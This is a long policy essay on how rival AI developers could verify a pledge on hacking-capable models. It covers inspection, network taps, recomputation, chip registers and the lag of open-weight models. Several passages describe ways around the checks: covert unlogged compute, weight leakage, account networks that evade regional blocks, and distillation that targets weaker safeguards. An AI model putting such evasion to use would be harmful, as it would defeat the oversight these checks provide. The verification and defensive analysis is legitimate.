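Regulators hear of incidents quickly. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and 24 hours where lives are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and the EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. But California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies. B would learn almost nothing about A from this reporting unless the two governments agreed to share incident reports.

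SB 53 also covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so the law may not cover some leading models.

A could still use SB 53 to make its pledge more credible. The act requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework and to announce any material change within 30 days. If A wrote the pledge into that framework, breaking it would also break California law, and the law would protect employees who reported the breach. But the maximum fine is only $1 million per violation, and the company decides how much to put in the framework. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, thezvi notes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

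Of the four laws, only the EU's AI Act could require similar safety information from both A and B, because it applies to powerful models on the EU market wherever their developers are based. Companies that sign the code send a report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office. They are also expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define the word. The act's preamble largely excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes.

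China's measures on generative AI require companies to register services that could influence public opinion, after a security assessment that deals largely with harmful content. The measures exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. Another developer could use the public list of registered services to confirm that a company had registered a chatbot, but could not learn from it how well the company's unreleased models could hack or what the company used them for.

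### Why enough inspection may be too much

States seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an arms race costs both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that this is because the information needed to prove compliance can also help a rival attack or overtake the inspected state. If any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also be dangerous, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

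One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to check whether Iraq had given up its banned weapons. But the same access could reveal how Saddam Hussein's security services protected him, and American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

The quarterly payoffs for A and B can show how this affects reciprocity. Suppose inspection costs each company an amount e every quarter in exposed secrets, and stops if the pledge collapses. Cheating still gains 2, but the loss from being discovered falls from 18 to 18 − 9e, because the pledge is worth less. The lowest detection rate that deters cheating is therefore

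d = 2 / (18 − 9e).

With no exposure, the required chance of catching a cheat is 11%. It rises to 22% when exposure (e) is 1 and to 44% when e is 1.5. Above about 1.8, even certain detection is not enough. Closer inspection helps only if it raises the chance of catching a cheat faster than it raises the required chance.

AI companies face a similar conflict. Reuters reports that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property. A would worry about revealing its training methods. B might worry about revealing where it gets its chips, or whether it distils American models, because the US government could respond with new restrictions.

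The conflict is less severe for A and B's pledge than for a limit on the pace of research. An evaluator needs test scores, customer records and a list of releases to check the pledge. Checking a 14-day wait before internal use would also require knowing when training ended and what researchers did next, which is much closer to the secrets each company wants to protect.

### Who could inspect A and B

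Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have each sent their own nationals to inspect the other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, so each country sees the evidence for itself. But in 2004 Brazil insisted on hiding parts of its uranium centrifuges from international inspectors to protect the design.

Direct exchange would be harder for A and B. A Chinese inspector at A might learn things that American export rules forbid A to share, and B could reasonably suspect that an American inspector would have to report to the American government. Inspectors from a third country would be easier to accept, particularly if each company could reject individuals. Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute and close ties to both countries, is one possible host. Its inspectors would need skills that few organisations have. A and B could pay them through a joint fund so that neither company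 paid them alone.

The inspectors could work on company laptops, leave all notes and evidence on site, and take home only a standard form. Reuters reports that American companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If A and B adopted this rule, the institute would need two separate teams and a supervisor who saw only the teams' results.

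Reading customer files would be a stronger check than submitting test applications under invented names. If A had improperly approved 2% of its customers, an inspector who read 100 randomly chosen files would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of them, assuming the files showed the fault. At 0.5%, the chance would be 39%. The inspector would also have to compare the customer list with payments and usage records, since A could leave a favoured customer off the list.

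The institute could then tell company B only whether company A had passed or failed. This would protect most secrets, as long as the tests and thresholds stayed fixed. If B could choose a new threshold each time, it could work out A's score on a 100-point test by asking seven times whether A had passed, halving the range of possible scores with each answer. The evaluator can also keep its test questions secret from the developer. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on a confidential testing method in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

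However, a simple pass would have hidden the doubts that Jurkovic and colleagues had about Anthropic's methods. The form should therefore allow a third result, "could not determine", so that neither company can earn a pass by withholding evidence. It should also record whether the company refused access.

A failed inspection would be harder to handle because B would have to act on the verdict without seeing the proof, and A could deny it. The institute could keep the evidence sealed on A's premises for a second team to review. Even then, inspectors could vouch only for the records and machines they had seen, so they would miss a copy of the model running in an undeclared data centre.

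## Checking data centres and chips without exposing secrets

An inspector can learn from A's customer files whether A vetted a buyer, but evidence of which model answered that buyer's requests has to come from the machines. Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions: whether A ran the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether A's known data centres did anything else, and whether A has data centres it never declared. A company that wants to cheat will look for the question inspectors are worst at answering, so the scheme is only about as reliable as their answer to that question.

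Suppose A sells a strong hacking model to vetted customers and a weaker one, which scored below the agreed level, to everyone else. A third-country institute wants to check that A never uses the strong model to answer unvetted customers.

### One check from start to finish

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival countries could check each other's data centres although neither trusts the other's chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add a way to count the chips first. Applied to A, a check would have five steps:

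1. A declares its data centres and the chips in each. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. A also registers a hash of each model's weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file.
2. Devices called network taps read everything that passes between the data centre and the outside world, and compute hashes of it. The institute receives only the hashes. A keeps the original data and a list of what each hash covers.
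3. Later, the institute picks some hashes at random. A must enter the matching data into a sealed computer room on its own site. If the data is missing or produces a different hash, A fails the check.
4. The room holds two sets of computers, one that A trusts and one that the institute trusts. Both rerun the sampled requests on the model that A says it used.
5. If both sets reproduce the recorded answers and find no breach, the room releases a confirmation and nothing else. If the answers differ, an investigation begins, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the two sets of computers disagree, nothing leaves the room until investigators know why.

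A, for its part, worries that the institute's taps might send out more than hashes. To prevent this, a glass splitter divides the light in the outgoing cable, giving A a copy of whatever the institute receives. A can then recompute the hashes and confirm that they match. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope because it is only fused glass and contains no chip.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify such a tap in detail. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested the design in hardware.

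A verifier can check training in a similar way. The developer saves intermediate results, and the verifier reruns randomly chosen segments to see whether each saved result leads to the next. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version in which the developer hashes these results and a customer recomputes selected blocks inside protected hardware. Baker and colleagues caution that a developer might fake the saved results, so the verifier also needs other tests.

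### How many samples are enough

If a share f of the logged batches breaks the rule, each recheck has a 1 − f chance of landing on an honest batch. A escapes only if all n rechecks do so, which means the chance of catching at least one bad batch is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance of discovery is 95%. With a fixed number of rechecks, this chance depends on how rare the bad batches are and hardly at all on the size of the log, so 300 rechecks work as well for 10 million batches as for 100,000. The table compares a 95% chance of discovery with 11%, the lowest rate that deterred cheating under the first set of quarterly payoffs.

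| Share of logged batches that break the rule | Rechecks for an 11% chance | Rechecks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 117 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,166 | 29,956 |

Random checks are good at catching a company that cheats on a large scale but are likely to miss one that does a single favour for one customer.

More rechecks also mean more false alarms. If an honestly reported batch fails to reproduce one time in 1,000, 300 rechecks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 5% per quarter would require an error rate below about one in 5,800.

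The formula covers only batches in the log. If A served its extra customers from machines with no tap, the share of bad batches in the log would be zero, and the institute would find nothing even if it rechecked every logged batch.

### Whether recomputation works

Step 4 assumes that a model will give the same answer when it receives the same prompt twice, which is often untrue. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic, which changes with the chip and with how many requests it handles at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

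Karvonen and colleagues found a way to tolerate this noise. A model normally picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, the verifier can repeat the draw. More than 98% of tokens then matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues tried to detect a provider that secretly ran a compressed copy of a model to save money. With 300 tokens of output, the test ranked a compressed batch as more suspicious than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. A second method, which compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens. Replacing the weaker model with the strong one should be easier to spot than compression, because their outputs would differ far more often. The method did less well when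 honest providers used different types of chip. For one model, the extra noise made a slight change in the randomness setting hard to distinguish from normal variation.

The verifier also needs less computing power than the developer did, because it can feed a whole recorded answer into the model at once instead of generating it token by token. This is typically three to five times faster.

Any tolerance for mismatches leaves some room to hide information. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days despite their device. Exact recomputation would remove most of the room for hiding information. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that software can predict the rounding and reproduce a model's output bit for bit, even without the same type of chip, if the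 developer records enough detail about how it ran the model.

But emulating a chip in software may be too slow for routine use. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much computing as running the real chip. Rechecking 300 batches would take as much as running 3 million normally, so the institute might reserve emulation for the few samples that fail a faster test.

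Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative that needs no sealed room, let a developer prove mathematically that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the data. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still describes the burden of existing proof systems as prohibitive.

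Field tests have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's account gives no error rates for either project.

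The most useful early product for A and B would be proof of which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verification, describes this as feasible with current methods. It adds that developers have their own reason to want such proof, because it could reveal tampering by insiders. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

### Finding work that is missing from the log

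Inspectors can find unlogged work in a known data centre by adding up chip-hours. If A declares 10,000 chips, it has 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If logged work and verified idle time account for 95% of them, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running all quarter. That would be too little for a training run that needs thousands of chips for months, but it could be enough to serve the strong model to a few favoured customers.

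Power meters could narrow this gap, because a chip draws current in different patterns for different kinds of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The chip answered requests, sat idle or trained a small model, sometimes with the training disguised. Kimpson fitted detection software only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar.

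The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five types of disguise. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In two other 2026 tests that Kimpson summarises, software that had learned from labelled examples identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Its detection rate fell as low as 43% against some disguises it had not seen before.

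One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real system would have to combine readings or use a much stricter trigger. The method depends on clean recordings of permitted work. With faulty recordings, the monitor sometimes missed hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but this exposes only some of the faults. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

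These tests would be more useful for a limit on training than for A and B, because serving the strong model and serving the weak one are both inference, and Kimpson's experiment did not try to tell two models apart. A power meter also cannot replace recomputation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power reading alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

### Six layers of verification

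Baker and colleagues combine these and other methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could answer all four questions on its own, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it works | What exists now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced some of the features; the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot | Designs that rival states would trust; perhaps replacing existing chips |
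| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Early designs and pilots | Software that can identify work from the traffic; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total use while trusted computers rerun samples | Small tests such as Kimpson's | Predicting the power each job should use; tamper-proof enclosures; trusted computing sites |
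| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | Ready to start | Evidence that they work when few people know of a breach |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Ready to start | Evidence on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Already in use | A way for other countries to check the findings |

The body of their report ranks the layers by readiness rather than by date. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation, but it will probably be possible to evade the technical ones until research advances substantially.

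The human layers of verification work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a breach. The technical layers may therefore be needed as the human ones weaken.

### What could be ready, and when

Scher and Thiergart consider three goals that governments might want to verify.

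The first is to locate AI chips. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places. A reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. This would avoid visits, but it requires chips that can keep their signing keys secret from their owners, and probably newer or modified hardware.

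The second goal is to confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Along with chip-hour accounts and recomputation, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Text answers would fit through the slow link, but the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training would not. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Recomputation is further off because it needs a computing site that both countries trust.

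The third goal, and the most relevant to A and B, is to confirm that a test result is genuine. A protected area of a chip can run only code that both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. The institute could use this to check that the model it tests has the same weights as the one A sells. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state.

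They expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. The main exception among the new devices was one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips.

A secure processor beside an AI chip can compare the chip's memory with the declared work, control the chip's connections to other chips, or block prohibited work. A sealed enclosure disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Aarne and Petrie think countries could scale up a basic version fairly quickly and reach very high assurance with enough time.

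Chinese and American companies would have little reason to trust each other's security processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two countries could design one together, justifying every choice to each other. Or each country could make its own, and a device containing both would lock whenever their results differed. Aarne and Petrie accept that duplication costs more, giving the example of an increase from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

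They also want inspectors in the factories and a detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the same sampling formula gives a 63% chance of examining at least one, compared with 0.1% for a single compromised device. A secret training project would need many such devices, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one might be enough to extract a powerful model.

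### Finding undeclared data centres

A sealed room and a perfect log are no help if B also has a secret data centre. Inspectors could look for one in satellite and infrared images, the records of data-centre equipment suppliers, financial accounts and news reports. Baker and colleagues regard these methods as supplements because they can miss a well-hidden site or work spread across many small ones.

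Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips. Few factories can make advanced chips, so following them from the factory is easier than searching a country for data centres. The parties would first have to agree which chips to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the parties could set an amount of computing power above which a breach becomes possible, and then track the types of chip that could supply it.

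Each chip would go on a register when it left the factory and stay there until somebody verifiably destroyed it. Inspectors would ask to see randomly chosen chips from the register. If 20,000 out of 2 million had gone to a secret site, 300 spot checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 2,000 had gone, the chance would be 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. Sampling can reveal a hidden site because the register lists every chip, wherever it is, whereas a workload log lists only what a known site reported.

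Inspectors don't have to visit every chip in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. It classes these tours as relatively established, and suggests that using such methods to enforce export controls would be a trial run for an international agreement.

The register would have to include chips already in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and was on course to ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Owners would have to declare those chips after the fact, and some might not. The register would also need records from Chinese chip makers, which American export controls cannot supply. Even a complete register would not reveal small-scale use, since Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for work that occupies thousands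 of chips for months.

### Can inspectors stand in for missing technology?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that rivals will trust each other's hardware. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Commercial security features also have a poor record, with Intel reporting that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technologies that on-chip checks would use.

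Hardware faults are also expensive to fix. Replacing 4 million H100s with an unfixable flaw would cost $120 billion, based on Baker and colleagues' figures. Separate sensors would be cheaper, but precise monitoring might require making and installing one for every chip, or millions in total.

Cankaya proposes that each side use its own computers and compare the results, instead of trying to build a chip that both sides trust. Both would need to trust only simple parts, such as glass splitters. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. No full-scale system has yet met these design targets. The plan also needs guards, cameras and inspections, because Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that a powerful state cannot tamper with unnoticed.

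Too few people do this work. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and short of money, and reports finding almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for treaties. That may be changing. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* brought together American, Chinese and other researchers to compare possible methods, though it too concluded that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

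Scher and Thiergart reply to the sceptics that greater physical access can often replace missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible today. It also has plenty of precedent, as AMC Insights (2026) found that the two parties inspected each other directly in 95% of the bilateral treaties in its dataset.

This reply is convincing for some of the four questions. Inspectors can count chips, watch doors and check seals with existing tools, but they cannot tell which model a rack is running by looking at it. To find out without trusted recomputation, they would have to examine A's code and data, the kind of exposure that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control rare. Inspection also takes a lot of labour and cannot run continuously.

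Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments strongly want an agreement to work. A and B could each let inspectors into their own buildings, but neither can let them into a cloud partner's data centre or make a chip factory hand over its sales records.

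## Planning for copies that run where nobody can watch

Inspectors can check the machines that A and B declare, and a complete register of chips might lead them to a large secret site. Neither method would find an untracked copy on a stranger's server.

### How a copy differs from a missile

Arms control is easier because weapons are physical objects. Missiles are built in factories and stored in silos, and satellites can photograph both. Firing a missile uses it up, and its path shows where it came from. If one country breaks a limit, the other can also build more missiles, and inspectors can later watch both countries scrap the extra ones.

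Copying a model's weights takes minutes or hours, running them doesn't use them up, and an inspector who watches someone delete one copy learns nothing about the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes publishing a strong hacking model as a permanent risk, because the developer gives up safeguards, monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model all at once.

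It is also hard to trace an attack to whoever supplied the model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI lets one person do what used to take a skilled team. Attackers also mix models. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report about a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude to attack as many as 100 organisations. If A and B had each supplied one of the models, each could blame the other.

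Retaliation also works differently once a model has been published. Suppose B publishes a model above the agreed level, and each company puts the harm from hackers at 6, as in the second payoff table. A now earns 2 if it holds back and 6 if it sells freely, so it sells freely. That lowers B's earnings by 3, but hackers keep B's model and get A's as well. If B had only sold hosted access improperly, it could have stopped, and both companies could have gone back to earning 10.

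### What fits on one server

A model of one trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file) takes up 500 GB if each is stored in four bits, or half a byte. AI servers commonly hold eight chips. Eight Nvidia H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the model with 140 GB left for its working data.

Current open-weight models range from somewhat below that size to almost three times as large. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) gives the sizes of the two largest models in the table.

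| Model | Parameters | Size at four bits each | Eight chips with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | H100 (640 GB) |
| The example | 1 trillion | 500 GB | H100 (640 GB) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | H200 (1,128 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | GB300 (about 2,300 GB) |

Moonshot's published Kimi K3 file is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), a little larger than the table suggests. Running the model well takes more hardware than just loading it into memory. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that it needs at least eight GB300 chips, and several servers for heavy traffic. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists a set-up with 64 or more chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model. The one-server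 example therefore holds for a strong model, but only barely for the strongest.

A model running on one server is enough to do harm. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to break into. But if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are also cheap, with AISI estimating that one run of this attack with another model, GLM-5.2, costs about $46.

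If inspectors checked 300 chips at random from a register of 2 million, they would have about a 0.1% chance of picking one of the eight in such a server. Even then, they would probably find the chip at its registered location, and the register doesn't record what chips run.

### Why a 2% detection rate is too low

Suppose A secretly gives a favoured customer a copy of its strongest model, and B has a 2% chance of discovering this each quarter. With the first set of quarterly payoffs, A is deterred if δ ≥ 1/(1 + d), where δ is the weight A puts on the next quarter and d is the quarterly chance of detection. At d = 2%, δ must be at least about 0.98.

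That requirement is hard to meet. An interest rate of 10% a year lowers δ to 0.976 by itself, so A would cheat even if it were certain that nothing else would end the pledge. At 5% interest, A would keep the pledge only if the chance of it ending for some other reason stayed below about 3% a year. The δ of 0.9 in the earlier examples implied a 28% chance a year.

At a 2% rate, the secret copy would also run for an average of 50 quarters, or twelve and a half years, before B found out. It would have a 67% chance of staying secret for the first five years, by which time the model would be long out of date.

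Open release has the opposite problem. A would discover it within hours but could not reverse it. More inspectors would not help in either case, so A and B need to know how copies get out.

### How copies get out

The simplest route is an open-weight release, which American developers choose as well as Chinese ones. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it as the best American open-weight model. A could therefore keep its pledge with B while an American competitor published something similar.

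Theft creates copies that only the thief knows about. Transferring 500 GB of weights takes 67 minutes at 1 gigabit per second but 46 days at 1 megabit per second, so a developer can gain time to notice a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold its weights. ChinaTalk lists stolen weights among the ways Chinese developers could benefit from American research. Theft also complicates the pledge, because if A's model turned up on a server in a third country, B could not tell whether somebody had stolen it or A had sold it, and A could claim theft in either case.

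When A licenses a copy abroad, it at least knows who received the copy, though not always who uses it. Whoever controls the hardware might be able to extract the weights, unless the chips keep them encrypted.

Distillation produces a near-copy of a model without moving the file. The copy lacks the original's safeguards but can have its dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with hacking or biological weapons even when the collected answers contained little about either. A could therefore pass on some hacking ability just by selling a good coding model.

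### Regional blocks and resold access

American developers try to keep Chinese rivals from using their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, for national security reasons. OpenAI does not offer its models in China either. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

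Resellers get round these blocks by running networks of accounts under false identities. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and some of this traffic went through other companies' cloud platforms. Resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Anthropic says the Chinese developer SenseTime bought some of them. If a customer of A resold access this way, A would have vetted only that customer while serving hundreds of other people.

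In February, Anthropic reported that distillation campaigns had generated more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and an answer) through about 24,000 accounts. Its September report covers more companies over different periods, so the table also gives a daily average.

| Developer | Reported in February | Reported in September | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
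| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | | |

These counts are probably incomplete. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure for May to July was five times as high. Either the traffic grew very quickly or Anthropic had missed much of it.

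Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls against China, though it has some outside support. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese developers of systematically extracting abilities from American models since 2024. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who replies that distillation is common throughout the industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to doing it secretly, through false accounts and without permission.

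For A and B, the campaigns show that a hosting developer can sometimes identify who is copying its model. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and it found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But identifying MiniMax did not stop it from collecting more data. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

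Developers' countermeasures have since improved. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk cites early evidence from Anthropic that such measures cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But a 90% cut would still have left Alibaba with 15 million exchanges, about as many as the three companies in the February report collected combined, and a 99% cut would have left it with 1.5 million.

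Hiding a model's reasoning still leaves other useful material exposed. When a model writes software, the customer can see the code and most of the steps the model took, and can check the code by running it. ChinaTalk also reports that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically when trained on these reconstructions.

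Safeguards can also send distillers to a less careful developer. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems, but Anthropic says the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it thought they had weaker safeguards. Anthropic never offered Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview to the general public, and it observed no distillation attempts against either. That is encouraging for a pledge built on vetting, although Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

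### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between hosted and open-weight models determines how long developers can keep an ability out of general circulation by restricting hosted access. For general ability, the lag is now about three or four months. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

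These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions.

The gap in hacking ability looks somewhat longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading models. In UK AISI and CAISI's tests, K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best models did in about 20. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

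AISI warns that past gaps do not show how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A gap of four to seven months would have ended between August and November. By then GLM-5.3 had caught up with leading hosted models at finding known flaws, according to Z.ai's own figures, but was still well behind at exploiting them.

### What one outsider's release does to the pledge

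A and B control only their own releases. Suppose a third developer, C, which has not joined the pledge, publishes a model. In the table, hackers cost A and B 6 each once any strong model is available, and C takes no customers from either. A company that keeps the pledge while the other breaks it earns 2 in every case.

| What C publishes | Each earns if both keep the pledge | A company earns by breaking it alone | Each earns if both break it | Result |
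|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 6 | Trust dilemma |
| A weaker model that does harm of 2 | 8 | 9 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| An equally strong model that does harm of 6 | 4 | 9 | 6 | No reason to hold back |

C can therefore weaken the pledge long before it catches up. Its weaker model lowers the amount of harm A and B can prevent from 6 to 4, which is less than the 5 a company gains by cheating. A and B could previously have relied on trust, but now they need the threat of retaliation. Once C publishes an equally strong model, A and B prevent no harm by holding back, and both would earn more by selling freely.

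There are many candidates for C. NDTV Profit reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. A DeepSeek engineer rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI could not be trusted to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

The pledge can still be worthwhile if C is some months behind. If C takes four months to reach the agreed level, A and B keep that ability away from most hackers for that long. They should therefore treat each threshold as temporary and raise it when an outsider publishes a model that passes it.

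### What open weights are good for

A limit on open weights also disadvantages people who have no interest in hacking. A hospital or government office can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and adapt the model to its work. It can also save money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Anthropic's comparable Opus 4.6.

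Cheap alternatives put pressure on the leading companies. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten with the most traffic in August, seven of them Chinese. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report with these figures partly advocacy.

Open weights also protect users from US government decisions. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access within hours of the US government's order in June 2026. Nobody could have taken a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 away from them. To a company in Brazil or India, a pledge that kept the best models on American and Chinese servers could look like an agreement between two suppliers to keep their customers dependent.

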